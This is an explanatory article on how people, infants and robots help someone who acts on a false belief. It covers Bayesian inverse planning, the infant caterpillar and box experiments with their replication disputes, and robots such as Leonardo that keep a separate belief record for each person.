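# Helping people who are mistaken about the world: assistants that infer a false belief and act on the intended goal

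## A goal, a false belief and four ways to respond

People often act on false beliefs. For example, someone might look for a bowl in the cupboard where they left it, unaware that a housemate has moved it. A child, robot or program watching them has to decide whether to help with the action they are attempting or the outcome they want. Helping with the outcome takes *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone else, because the helper has to notice that the person's belief is false and then work out what the person wants. Developmental psychologists study this ability in infants, and computer scientists have been trying to build versions of it into machines since the 1980s.

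Bernard Williams gives an example in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay, 2009) ranks among the most influential papers in ethics. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Yet if the man does drink it, we can explain that he did so because he wanted gin and thought this was gin. The explanation would have the same form if the stuff really were gin. The man is acting rationally relative to his false belief.

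This man wants to drink what is in this bottle, and he wants to drink gin. He wants the contents of the bottle only because he is mistaken about what they are. If he learned the truth, he would no longer want them, but he would still want gin. This suggests a rough test for a person's *intended goal*, meaning the outcome they are trying to bring about as opposed to the action they ask for or attempt. The intended goal is what they would still want after finding out the truth.

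The test requires the goal to be the person's own. Williams also considers someone who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. If that indifference does not come from a false belief and deliberation would not change it, then on Williams's account the man has no reason of this kind to take the medicine. By the same standard, a friend who swaps the petrol for water because gin is unhealthy may help the drinker but does not serve his intended goal.

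### Four responses

Suppose the man asks a friend to pour, and the friend knows what the bottle holds.

The friend could pour the petrol. This is *literal help*, which means doing or completing the action the person attempts or requests. The friend could instead fetch real gin from the kitchen and pour it without comment. This is *acting around* the belief, which means bringing about the intended goal directly, without first changing the false belief. The man gets his drink but still thinks the bottle on the table is gin. If the friend tells him "that's petrol", the friend is *correcting* the belief by giving him information meant to replace it with a true one. Correction alone leaves him without a drink. The friend could also *stay silent*, neither helping nor informing. This would be very wrong if the man were about to drink petrol, but it seems much less serious if he has decided on a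 beer, even though he still thinks the bottle is gin.

The responses can also be combined. A friend who explains that the liquid is petrol and then pours some gin has corrected the belief and met the goal.

Robots have the same options. In an example from *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022), Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves it to another. When she comes back to make soup, a semi-humanoid robot called Pepper can either tell her where the bowl is now or put it back where she expects to find it, which changes the world to match her belief. The paper's first formulation also allowed a bad plan, in which Pepper told Alice that the bowl was no longer in the first cabinet and then moved it somewhere new. Alice would then have known that her original plan wouldn't work, but she would still have had to search for the bowl. The revised formulation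 rules this out by requiring at least one plan that should work given the robot's information and that, by the robot's estimate, Alice also expects to work.

*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a purer case of correcting. The robot keeps a record of where objects are and an estimate of where the person thinks they are. It finds the objects for which the two differ by more than a set distance, uses a language model to identify which of these matter for the person's current activity, and notifies the person about those.

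*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of robot helpers in simulated homes, includes silence as a response. A character named David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot does nothing while the belief doesn't affect what he is doing. Once the belief stops him from finding the apple, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. The timing is hard to get right. The researchers' own system reached a precise intervention rate of about 37%, and general vision-language models applied directly to the task stayed at roughly 12% or below.

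### What the person can be wrong about

The gin drinker has a false *belief about the state*, meaning that he is wrong about how things are now. *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (Pollack, 1986) gives a more ordinary example. Someone wants to know how her friend Kathy is feeling, so she plans to look up the hospital's number, ring, and ask for Kathy's room. But Kathy has already gone home. The caller understands how telephones and hospitals work, and learning that one fact would correct her mistake.

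Other mistakes concern what an action will do. A person's *internal model* is their belief, often unspoken, about what their actions will cause. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan and found that some thought of the thermostat as a valve, with a higher setting making the heat come out faster. One of them, a well-educated man named Bill, compared it to a car's gas pedal. When cold, he might turn the dial up high to get hot air quickly, then turn it down. But an ordinary furnace of the kind Kempton describes runs at one speed, and the thermostat only switches it on and off, so a house gets to 68°F no sooner with the dial at 85. Bill knows that the room is cold and where the dial points, but he is wrong about the effect of turning it. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

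The distinction matters to a helper because a wrong internal model tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly and may resist correction. Kempton cites research on everyday theories of motion in which students kept their mistaken ideas through formal physics teaching, fitting what they heard in class to what they already believed. There may also be no time to explain. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road as examples of what happens when a simplified internal model departs from reality. The skidding driver needs the car back on its intended path within a second or two.

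Pollack had already handled mistakes of this sort in SPIRIT, a small program that answered questions about computer mail. In her example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. But Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not apply to system managers. A good reply gives the command and adds that it won't keep Tom out. In a variant where the requested setting does not exist, the reply says so and suggests moving the file into a password-protected directory, which will keep Tom from reading it. Earlier question-answering systems could not produce such replies in a principled way. Their designers had assumed that the user and the system held identical beliefs about what actions do, which makes it hard even to recognise a plan based on a mistake as a plan.

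Being wrong is also different from not knowing. If the bottle had no label and the man had no idea what was in it, he would probably sniff it or ask. A false belief leads a person to act confidently in the wrong direction, whereas ignorance more often leads him to search, ask or hesitate. In terms of probability, the mistaken man puts most of his confidence on a state of the world that isn't the actual one, while the ignorant man spreads his confidence over several. Williams also distinguished the two. A person may believe he has a reason to do something when he has none, or he may have a reason without knowing it because he is unaware of some fact. The gin drinker could be in both positions at once if he mistakes the petrol for gin and doesn't know that there is a bottle of gin in the kitchen.

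The difference between not knowing something and holding a false belief affects how engineers build a helper. Some earlier robots reasoned about other people with a logic of knowledge, in which whatever a person knows is true. Such a logic can express that Alice does not know where the bowl is, but not that she is sure it is in a cabinet where it isn't. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* therefore uses a logic of belief, which requires a person's beliefs to be consistent but not to be true. Psychologists have to separate the two cases experimentally, and the results can be mixed. In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022), children looked in much the same places whether the other person held a false belief or merely lacked the information, but their subsequent actions differed between the two conditions.

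### Working back from the action

A helper has to infer both the belief and the goal from what the person does and, with luck, from what the person has had a chance to see. As the gin example suggests, a goal and a belief explain an action in the same way whether or not the belief is true. The helper can therefore assume that the person is acting sensibly given what they believe, and ask which combination of belief and goal would make the action sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe this method as "running the principle of rationality in reverse". It is called inverse planning because it reverses ordinary planning, which goes from a goal and a belief to an action.

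Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term is the prior, or how plausible each pair of goal and belief was before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that goal and belief would act as the person did. The helper multiplies the two for every pair and scales the results so that they add up to one.

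The likelihood comes from a model of how people choose. A *policy* gives the probability of each action for a person with a given goal and belief. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. Rewards are commonly turned into a policy with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The value of an action is the reward the person can expect from it, given what they believe. The person nearly always picks the action that looks best to them when β is large, and chooses more erratically when it is small.

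In this example with invented numbers, somebody has moved an object from box A to box B. A person now pulls at the lid of box A. They may want the object, or they may want one of the boxes open for its own sake, with nothing to indicate beforehand which one. The helper starts with a probability of 0.8 that the person wants the object and 0.2 that they want a box open.

Suppose the helper knows that the person missed the move. Someone who wants the object and thinks it is still in A will pull at A with probability, say, 0.9. Someone who just wants a box open will choose A half the time. Multiplying by the prior probability of each goal gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The probability that the person wants the object is therefore 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88, so the helper should open box B.

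Now suppose the person watched the move. Someone who wants the object then has almost no reason to go to box A, so the likelihood drops to 0.05, which allows for slips. The products are 0.04 and 0.10, and the probability that the person wants the object falls to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29. Helping with box A is now the better choice. The pull and the prior over goals are the same in both cases, so the answer changes only because the person saw the move.

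Often the helper will not know that either. If the helper thinks it equally likely that the person saw the move or missed it, there are four pairs to compare:

| Saw the move? | Goal | Prior | Chance of pulling A | Product | Probability after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed it | The object | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Missed it | A box open | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Saw it | The object | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
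| Saw it | A box open | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The most likely single explanation is that the person wants the object and is wrong about where it is. The total probability that they want the object has hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, while the probability that they missed the move has risen from 0.50 to 0.85. The helper has therefore learned a lot from this one pull about the person's belief and almost nothing about their goal. With different priors, the same pull would change these probabilities by different amounts, which is why a false belief and an unusual goal can be hard to tell apart. Psychologists have used similar two-box tasks with infants and, in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, with apes.

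Bill's use of his thermostat shows how the inference can go wrong outside a toy example. He told Kempton that turning the dial right up struck him as "sinful", so he sometimes set it to the temperature he eventually wanted and put up with the cold. On those days he behaved exactly like someone who understands thermostats, and an observer who didn't know his reason would have wrongly inferred that he did.

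Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason this way, using cartoons of a student looking for lunch. His campus has two parking spots for three food trucks, which serve Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who watched judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck would be in the far spot, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

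Across 73 such scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student's beliefs were always true reached 0.72 for desires but did no better than chance for beliefs (−0.02). A simpler model that used only cues from the student's movements matched the full model on beliefs (0.77), but it needed ten fitted weights and did worse on desires (0.62). The belief judgements alone therefore don't show that people invert a model of planning. That claim depends on one model accounting for both kinds of judgement, and the evidence comes from fairly simple cartoons.

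The version that assumes true beliefs matters because many methods for learning what people want make the same assumption. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and standard methods assume that the person understands how their actions affect the world. Reddy and colleagues point out that when this is false, the program learns the wrong rewards. An observer who assumes that people's beliefs are true, and who sees a man pour himself a glass of petrol, has to conclude that he likes petrol. In *shared autonomy*, an automatic helper alters a person's commands to a machine or combines them with its own. The problem is just as practical there, because the helper acts on its guess about the person's intentions while the person is still steering.

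## Infants who help an adult with a false belief

The traditional test of whether a child understands false beliefs is a story followed by a question. A character puts an object in one box and leaves, someone else moves it to another box, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Most children answer correctly only from about age four. Younger children usually name the box the object is really in.

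In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched for an object in its actual location, which she could not have known, than when she searched where she had last seen it. Critics replied that the infants might just have noticed something odd. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, studied how infants helped an adult instead of how long they looked. Children start helping adults with practical problems at around 14 months, and a child who helps a mistaken adult in the right way would seem to need some idea of the adult's mistake.

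### Two boxes and a caterpillar

The child sat on a cushion next to an assistant, a metre from two wooden boxes. A man opened and shut both boxes with interest and then left to fetch a toy. While he was out, the assistant taught the child to lock and unlock the lids with a wooden pin, a skill the man lacked. The man came back with a stuffed caterpillar, showed it off for about a minute and a half, and put it in one of the boxes.

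In the false-belief condition, the man said he had forgotten his keys, went out and closed the door. The assistant invited the child to play a trick on him. She giggled and checked the door as she moved the toy caterpillar to the other box, locked both boxes and gestured to the child to keep quiet. In the true-belief condition, the man stayed and watched her move the toy, murmuring "Aha" at each step. He looked away to tie his shoes only when she put in the locking pins, so he knew where the toy was but not why the lids wouldn't open.

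From then on he did the same thing in both conditions. He went to the box where he had first put the toy, which was now empty, and pulled twice at the lid. Then he said "Hm" and sat down between the boxes, looking disappointed. He glanced at the floor and at the child but never at either box. If the child did nothing for ten seconds, the assistant said "Go on, you can help him!", and more prompts followed if necessary.

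As in the two-box calculation above, the right help depends on what the adult saw. If he saw the caterpillar being moved to the other box, the child should open the box he pulled at, which is literal help. If he missed the move, he probably wants the caterpillar, and the child should go to the other box.

| Age | Man missed the move: child chose the toy's box | Man saw the move: child chose the box he pulled at |
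|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

The difference between conditions was statistically significant at all three ages. The 18-month-olds also beat chance in each condition separately, though the false-belief result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043). The 16-month-olds did not beat chance in both conditions, because they split almost evenly between the boxes when the man had watched the move. Buttelmann and colleagues suggested that helping was still too new to these infants, that they had trouble resisting the caterpillar, or that the ability was still developing.

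The main analysis leaves out 119 of the 219 infants tested. Forty-four of these did not help at all, and 32 helped only when a parent went along. The rest were excluded because of fussiness, errors by parents or experimenters, or attempts to grab the caterpillar during the move. Adding back the 32 barely changes the results. Among 18-month-olds, 23 of 31 then chose the toy's box in the false-belief condition, and 23 of 29 chose the other box in the true-belief condition. But it is unknown what the 44 would have done, so the results apply only to infants who were ready to help a man they had just met. Far fewer of the 2.5-year-olds were excluded, seven out of 31.

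A child could perhaps pass by grasping only that the man did not know where the toy was. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) argue that children might pass several infant tasks by tracking whether someone is aware of an event, without representing what that person believes. Buttelmann and colleagues thought that ignorance was not enough here. If the child understood only that the man did not know where the caterpillar was, his pulling at the box would not suggest that he wanted it. The child also has to understand that he believes the caterpillar is in that box. The children's choice cannot be explained just by the toy being more attractive than an empty box, because it was equally attractive when the man had watched the move, and most of the 18-month-olds left it alone then.

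This argument assumes that the child has no other way of telling what the man wants. Most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

### Telling and warning

In the false-belief condition, seven of the twelve 2.5-year-olds tried to tell the man where the toy was as he went to the empty box, or even earlier. Only one did so in the true-belief condition, in which he had seen the toy being moved. Among the infants, ten told him in the false-belief condition, mostly by pointing, and four did in the true-belief condition. Six infants pointed out the pin on the box he was trying to open when he knew where the toy was, compared with two in the false-belief condition. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the children tended to tell him what he needed to know, about the toy's location in one condition and the lock in the other.

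Telling the man where the toy is corrects his belief, while fetching the toy can help him without correcting it. The two are hard to distinguish in the box task, because a child who opens the toy's box in front of the man gives him what he wants and also shows him where it was.

One 2.5-year-old told the man where the caterpillar was as he came back in. He followed the script and pulled at the empty box anyway, and she opened that box for him. Buttelmann and colleagues excluded her because she had in effect switched conditions. They reasoned that she assumed he now knew the truth and so must want this box for some other reason. Including her would not have changed the significance of the results. One child is weak evidence, and she may just have been going along with a man who had ignored her. Still, her behaviour is what one would expect from a helper who interprets the same action differently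 once the person's belief has changed. A child who had simply decided that he wanted the caterpillar would have had no obvious reason to open the empty box.

Most of the help in this experiment came after the man had made his mistake. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012), in *18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance*, tested whether infants would step in before a mistake. A woman first showed disgust at crumpled tissues and similar objects. She later played with a toy at two containers, left it in one of them and went out. While she was away, a second woman came to clean, put the toy in her pocket and left something disgusting in both containers. The first woman then returned, said that they could play again, and walked slowly towards the table along a roped-off path. The infants had about 30 seconds to react before she reached into a container.

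The infants pointed more often at the container where the adult had left the toy, averaging 0.71 times per trial against 0.41 for the other container. In a second experiment, which equalised the attention she paid to the two containers before leaving, the averages were 0.38 and 0.18. In a third, she handed the toy to her colleague on the way out, so she did not know which container it would end up in, and the infants pointed at both about equally (0.44 and 0.46). Each experiment involved 19 infants.

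With the caterpillar, a child could follow the simple rule that people who don't know where something is will get it wrong, and only one box was wrong. Putting the toy in someone's pocket was a clever change because it made both containers wrong, so the rule gave no reason to prefer either. The infants' preference therefore seems to reflect where the woman thought her toy was, not just her ignorance of where it was. This procedure also involved no trick, which became important later.

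The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. On the first trial, seven of eleven infants in the first experiment and five of eight in the second pointed first at the expected container, and neither result is distinguishable from chance. The main comparisons used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. It is also unclear what the infants meant by pointing, because the container no longer held the toy and also held something unpleasant. The researchers interpret the pointing as a warning about the tissues. If so, the infants helped the adult avoid the tissues but did not tell her that the toy was gone.

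Knudsen and Liszkowski also describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which 18-month-olds pointed an adult to an object's new location before she went looking for it. Infants did not point when she had seen the move or did not intend to find the object.

### A spoon in the block box

By 2014 the caterpillar experiment faced two objections. The assistant had behaved sneakily only in the false-belief condition, which might have drawn the infants' attention to the hidden toy. The infants might also have known that people look for things where they last saw them, without knowing anything about beliefs. *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task* (Buttelmann, Over and colleagues, 2014) reported a test that avoided both problems.

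An experimenter and an assistant took three boxes from a shelf. Each had pictures of toy blocks on it and a block inside, and the experimenter built a small tower with the blocks. The fourth box looked the same but held a spoon. The experimenter was present for this discovery in one condition and out of the room in the other. The assistant acted equally surprised in both, and nobody behaved sneakily. The experimenter later came back with an empty bowl, so she could plausibly want either a spoon for the bowl or another block for the tower. She reached for the fourth box, failed to get it and said "I need it." The assistant then uncovered a different block and a different spoon and asked the infant to get it for the experimenter.

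Of the 18 infants whose experimenter had missed the discovery, 12 gave her a block. Of the 18 whose experimenter had seen the spoon, 12 gave her a spoon. Neither group's choices differed significantly from chance, so the finding depends on the difference between the groups, which was narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The analysis excluded another 21 infants, including 11 who kept an object or gave it to a parent. When the researchers included those 11, the pattern was similar but no longer significant (p = 0.092).

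Handing over a block in this experiment is a particularly clear case of helping someone with a false belief. The infant knows that the box the experimenter is reaching for holds a spoon, and fetching the spoon wouldn't help her. The experimenter had also never seen a block in that box, so the infant can't be following a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Buttelmann and colleagues concede that one could invent other rules afterwards, such as that people expect a box to contain what is pictured on it, but that rule covers only one of the two conditions. By their count, it would take three separate rules to explain the results with the caterpillar and the spoon, whereas attributing beliefs explains all of them.

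Sneakiness does not seem to fully explain the results, since infants here and in Knudsen and Liszkowski's experiments did something similar without any trick. A more general objection is that an infant might have associated each experimenter with a different object based on the experimenters' earlier behavior alone. The one who missed the discovery had handled only blocks, while the one who saw the spoon had remarked on how strange it was.

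### Knowing what he wants without knowing what he thinks

The rival account of the caterpillar experiment comes from Perner and Roessler's work on *teleology*. On this view, young children explain an action by the facts that make it worth doing, without considering what the person believes those facts are. *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a birthday party at which it starts to rain. A child sees that the cake would be better off under a shelter, knows where there is one, and takes the cake there. The child treats it as a fact that a dry cake is better than a wet one, and doesn't need to consider whether anyone else wants the cake dry or where they believe the shelter is.

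On this account, the man in the false-belief condition of the box experiment has been enjoying a toy that appears to be his, and he stops only to get his keys. The assistant moves the toy behind his back, much as in a game of hide-and-seek. All of this suggests that he will come back for the toy and that having it would be good for him. When he goes to the empty box, the child sees that he has made a mistake, because the toy is in the other one, and corrects him. In the true-belief condition, he watches somebody else move the toy, doesn't object, and wanders off to close a door. He no longer seems very interested in the toy, so when he pulls at the empty box, the child has no strong reason to think he wants the toy and helps him open the box.

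In terms of the earlier calculation, the man's behaviour before the pull changes the prior probability that he wants the toy. The child can work out how to help from that probability and the toy's true location, without considering what the man believes.

In *How to help*, Allen (2015) had already found a sign of this in the original data. The seven 2.5-year-olds who told the man where the toy was did so before he had failed to open anything. According to Buttelmann and colleagues, a child works out that he wants the toy by watching him struggle with the wrong box, but these children apparently expected him to want it as soon as he came back. Allen also thought it strange that 16-month-olds did well when the man's belief was false but no better than chance when it was true, since under most theories true beliefs should be easier. Infants who were just drawn to the toy would produce that pattern.

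Allen then tested children aged three to five. In a repeat of the false-belief condition, 84% of 25 children chose the toy's box. In the "clairvoyance" condition, the adult came back and pulled at the box that contained the toy, although she had good reason to think it was empty. Allen reasoned that children who took her belief into account should conclude that she wanted an empty box and open the other one. But 82% of 22 children opened the box with the toy.

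This is less damaging than it looks, because someone who pulls at a box she thinks is empty may want that particular box. A child who opens it for her is giving literal help, just as the children did in the original true-belief condition. Priewasser and colleagues, who agree with Allen in the larger argument, also found his reasoning unpersuasive here. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, adds that the toy and the pull pointed to the same box, so a puzzled child had no reason to go anywhere else.

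In Allen's third condition, the adult explained that Oscar the Grouch was outside taking toys, filled one box with toys to protect them, and left. The assistant then moved the toys to the other box. The adult returned with her arms full and tried to open the box she thought was empty. To help her, a child had to open the box that was now empty. Instead, 25% of five-year-olds, 43% of four-year-olds and 88% of three-year-olds went to the full box. Allen concluded that the social situation guides how older children interpret an action. Buttelmann replied that this task is different and harder, because the person wants to avoid the object, and that one cannot assume infants would behave like preschoolers. The three-year-olds' result is hard for either side to explain. They had heard what the adult needed and knew which box was empty, so teleological reasoning should have been enough.

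Buttelmann suggested running two nearly identical conditions with infants of the original ages, one with the trick and one without. That would measure how much the trick contributes, but it wouldn't test the other cues, such as whose toy it seems to be.

### The third box

Priewasser and colleagues first tried to repeat the original experiment. Buttelmann visited their laboratory in Salzburg, provided a video and gave written comments on their procedure, so the replication was about as faithful as one could expect. The final sample was 28 children aged 20 to 32 months.

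In the false-belief condition, 13 of 14 children went for the toy's box. Two of them had first opened the empty box and gleefully shown the adult that there was nothing in it, before revealing the caterpillar. Under the original scoring rules, which count only the first box, the figure is 11 of 14. Both figures are in line with 2009, when 76% of the 18-month-olds and 2.5-year-olds together chose the toy's box. In the true-belief condition, however, only 43% opened the empty box that the adult had tried, compared with 81% in 2009. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but noted that most children seemed unsure what the adult wanted.

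Because so many children fetched the toy in both conditions, the difference between conditions was not significant on a two-tailed test under either scoring. The researchers did not count this as evidence against the original effect. The data were 2.81 times as probable if the conditions differed as if they did not. This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and by convention a value below 3 is inconclusive.

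Their main test, with 90 children, added a third box, C, which had never contained the toy. The toy started in box A, and the assistant moved it to box B while the adult was away. In the new false-belief condition, the adult came back and tried to open C. She still believed the toy was in A, but that belief could not explain her interest in C. The researchers argued that children who infer the goal from the belief should conclude that she wants C open for some other reason and help her open it, while children who already expect her to want the toy should take her to B.

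Eighteen children went to B and six to C. (Two of the 18 opened C first to show that it was empty.) To measure the support for each theory, the researchers took its forecast from the 2009 results. For the belief theory, they used the true-belief condition, in which 30 of 37 children had chosen the box the man pulled at. For teleology, they used the false-belief condition, in which 28 of 37 had chosen the toy's box. Compared with the hypothesis that children had no preference between B and C, the Bayes factor was 0.00076 for the belief forecast and 17.86 for the teleological one. The data were therefore more than 20,000 times as probable under the teleological forecast as under the belief forecast.

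The experiment was flawed because 53% of all the children's choices went to the middle box, which was nearest to them. Without those choices, the Bayes factors were 0.005 and 9.09, which still favour teleology but less strongly. When the original set-up was repeated with a third box, children showed no significant preference for either A or B. The result also doesn't show what the children were responding to. Priewasser and colleagues list ownership, interest and the trick as possible cues, and say there could be many more. An account this flexible is hard to refute, and they admit that teleology alone does not predict how keen children should be to open an empty box.

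### Whether the belief theory made that prediction

The Bayes factors compare two predictions, so they count against the belief theory only if it predicts that children will help with box C. The philosopher Pierre Jacob denied this in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* (2017). On the belief theory, children can also notice that the toy is the adult's and that she is keen on it, just as teleologists say. They will then be puzzled when she pulls at box C, since neither her belief nor anything she has done with that box explains it. But they know she wants her toy and is wrong about where it is, so the most useful thing they can do is give it to her. In the old true-belief condition, by contrast, the man had chosen box A himself earlier, which made it easier to suppose he had some purpose involving it.

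This defence is reasonable, because a strong enough expectation that somebody wants the toy should outweigh one odd pull, even for a child who understands beliefs. But the original experiment was supposed to be one that a child could not pass without understanding the adult's false belief. Priewasser and two of her colleagues replied under the article that children don't need that belief if they already know from the earlier events that the adult will want her toy. In that case, they wrote, "we have ruined the force of Buttelmann's demonstration".

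Jacob replied that children must consider the adult's false belief earlier, when they work out that she wants the toy. They expect her to want it because they saw the assistant move it sneakily, and they can recognise the move as sneaky only if they see that it is meant to give the adult a false belief. If she had never known where the toy was, moving it would not have been a trick. His critics had already argued that small children love hide-and-seek without understanding the deception involved, and can seem unaware that the seeker isn't supposed to know where to look. Young children do often help the seeker find what is hidden.

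Jacob's second objection was to teleology itself. He argued that a child who explains actions only by real facts should find the man's behaviour in the original false-belief condition baffling, because no fact gives him a reason to open an empty box. The teleologists reply that the child can see it as an error, because the man should get his toy, which is in B, and he has gone to A. To recognise an error in this sense, the child needs to know only the man's goal and the true state of the world. Recognising the error doesn't explain why he made it or predict what he will do next, but the child can open the right box without knowing either.

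The teleologists seem to have the stronger argument about the original experiment, although they have not shown that infants lack a grasp of belief. The three-box result is compatible with Jacob's version of the belief theory, but his version drops the claim that children must use the false belief to identify the goal, and that claim made the 2009 result so striking. Knudsen and Liszkowski's experiments are harder for the teleologists to explain. The toy was gone and the infants still favoured one of two equally wrong containers, so teleologists who appeal only to the goal and the facts need some other explanation for that preference.

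### Replications and related tests

In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) reviewed the attempts to repeat the caterpillar experiment. Three studies, including Priewasser's, found that children responded differently depending on what the adult had seen, but did not replicate the original finding that children's choices were above chance within each condition. Children could produce this pattern by tracking beliefs, but they could equally produce it by distinguishing someone who knows from someone who doesn't.

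Another attempt, by Crivello and Poulin-Dubois, found no effect. They sat the infants at a table, partly because having them walk to the boxes had led to so many exclusions in 2009. In the false-belief condition, 37% of 41 infants succeeded in the first experiment, and 58% succeeded in a second with the boxes slightly further away. Neither figure was above chance. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate attributed these results to the short distance, which they thought had encouraged infants to grab whatever was nearest. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that if infants had been grabbing impulsively, more of them would have touched both boxes at once.

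The 2009 result for adults with a false belief has therefore held up best. When an adult has missed the move and pulls at the empty box, most toddlers who help take him to the toy. Studies in Salzburg and Stirling found this again, as did Allen with older children, but Crivello and Poulin-Dubois did not find it in infants. The other result, that toddlers help open the empty box when the adult knows where the toy is, has been much less reliable. Without it, fetching the toy is weak evidence that children understand the adult's belief, because a child who always fetched the toy would do the same in the false-belief condition.

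In a related task, an adult points at a box and asks for the object in it, unaware that someone has swapped the contents of two boxes. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2010) reported that 17-month-olds could interpret this request and mostly brought her the object from the other box. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, repeated the task in two laboratories with 48 infants of the same age, twice as many as in each original experiment, and the infants chose at chance. Two-year-olds mostly went to the box the adult was pointing at, whatever she believed. In a later version, every child between three and a half and four and a half did the same. Adults who watched a video of the same scene usually picked the other object.

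Wenzel and colleagues don't rule out that the children had some idea of her belief. Young children find it very hard to go against a pointing finger, and some of these children did better on ordinary story questions about false beliefs than on the request. A helper who sees an adult tug at a lid and fail has more freedom to choose a response than one who receives a direct request. By contrast, the researchers describe the caterpillar results as "at least partially replicable", though they accept that these results may have more to do with understanding goals.

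The looking experiments that first suggested early belief understanding have fared worse. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds using the original materials, and the team included two of the original authors. Only about half of the children looked towards where the person was about to act, so the method did not reliably get them to anticipate actions in the first place. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues also describe an experiment modelled on Onishi and Baillargeon's in which a toy crane replaced the adult. The infants' looking times followed the same pattern as in the original experiment, although adults who saw the crane did not think it had any beliefs.

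If children used a single understanding of belief in all these tasks, those who passed one should tend to pass the others. The few studies that tested this found no such link.

*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) still treats the question as open, and describes a middle position that Apperly and Butterfill proposed in 2009. Infants may "register" what another person has encountered and where, and expect the person to act accordingly, without representing a belief as something that could be true or false. A child with this ability could see that the man last encountered the caterpillar at box A, and fetch it for him from box B. This account fits the block-box experiment less easily, because the experimenter had never encountered a block in the fourth box.

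Such an ability should fail mainly when someone is mistaken about what a thing is. Cognition and Culture's *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet’s belief* explains that this view predicts toddlers will manage when someone is wrong about an object's location, but not when the person knows the object under one description and not another. The gin drinker's mistake was also about identity. The evidence is divided. Fizke and colleagues used a helping task and found no sign that toddlers understood false beliefs about identity. *Seeing the World From Others’ Perspective* (2022) reports that another person's belief about what an object was affected how long 14-month-olds searched for it in a box. This held only for infants who had themselves grasped that one object could have two identities, and the experiment measured searching, not helping.

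## Household robots that track what each person has seen

Engineers who want a robot to help as those infants did have to specify every step. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) does this for Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab. In the main test, a person tries to open a locked box to get a snack, unaware that somebody has moved the snack. Leonardo has to work out which snack the person wants and help them get it, without either speaking.

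### A separate set of beliefs for each person

Leonardo's perception system turns sensor readings into short descriptions, such as a red button at a certain position. Its belief system groups descriptions that seem to come from the same object, merges them with what it has already stored, and discards outdated entries. This gives the robot a running record of each object's position and state.

To estimate what a person believes, Leonardo runs a second copy of this process on less data. If O is the set of observations the robot has just made, the person's copy receives

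O′ = { P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1 }

V(o) is 1 if the person can see the thing observed and 0 if they can't. Leonardo works this out by projecting a cone from the person's position in the direction they are facing, then removing anything behind an obstacle it has detected. P converts positions from the robot's point of view to the person's. When several people are in the room, Leonardo keeps a separate copy for each.

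Because the robot keeps a separate record for each person, false beliefs need no special treatment. If someone swaps the snacks in two boxes while a person is away, the robot updates its own record but not that person's. When the person returns and sees that the boxes are now shut, the robot adds this to their record, which still has each snack in its original box. Labeling each object in the robot's own record as visible or invisible to the person would be simpler but not enough, because the labels wouldn't preserve what the person saw before leaving.

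The method assumes that people notice what is in front of them and learn about the room only by looking. If a housemate had told the person in the hallway about the swap, Leonardo would still treat them as mistaken.

### Running the robot's own actions in reverse

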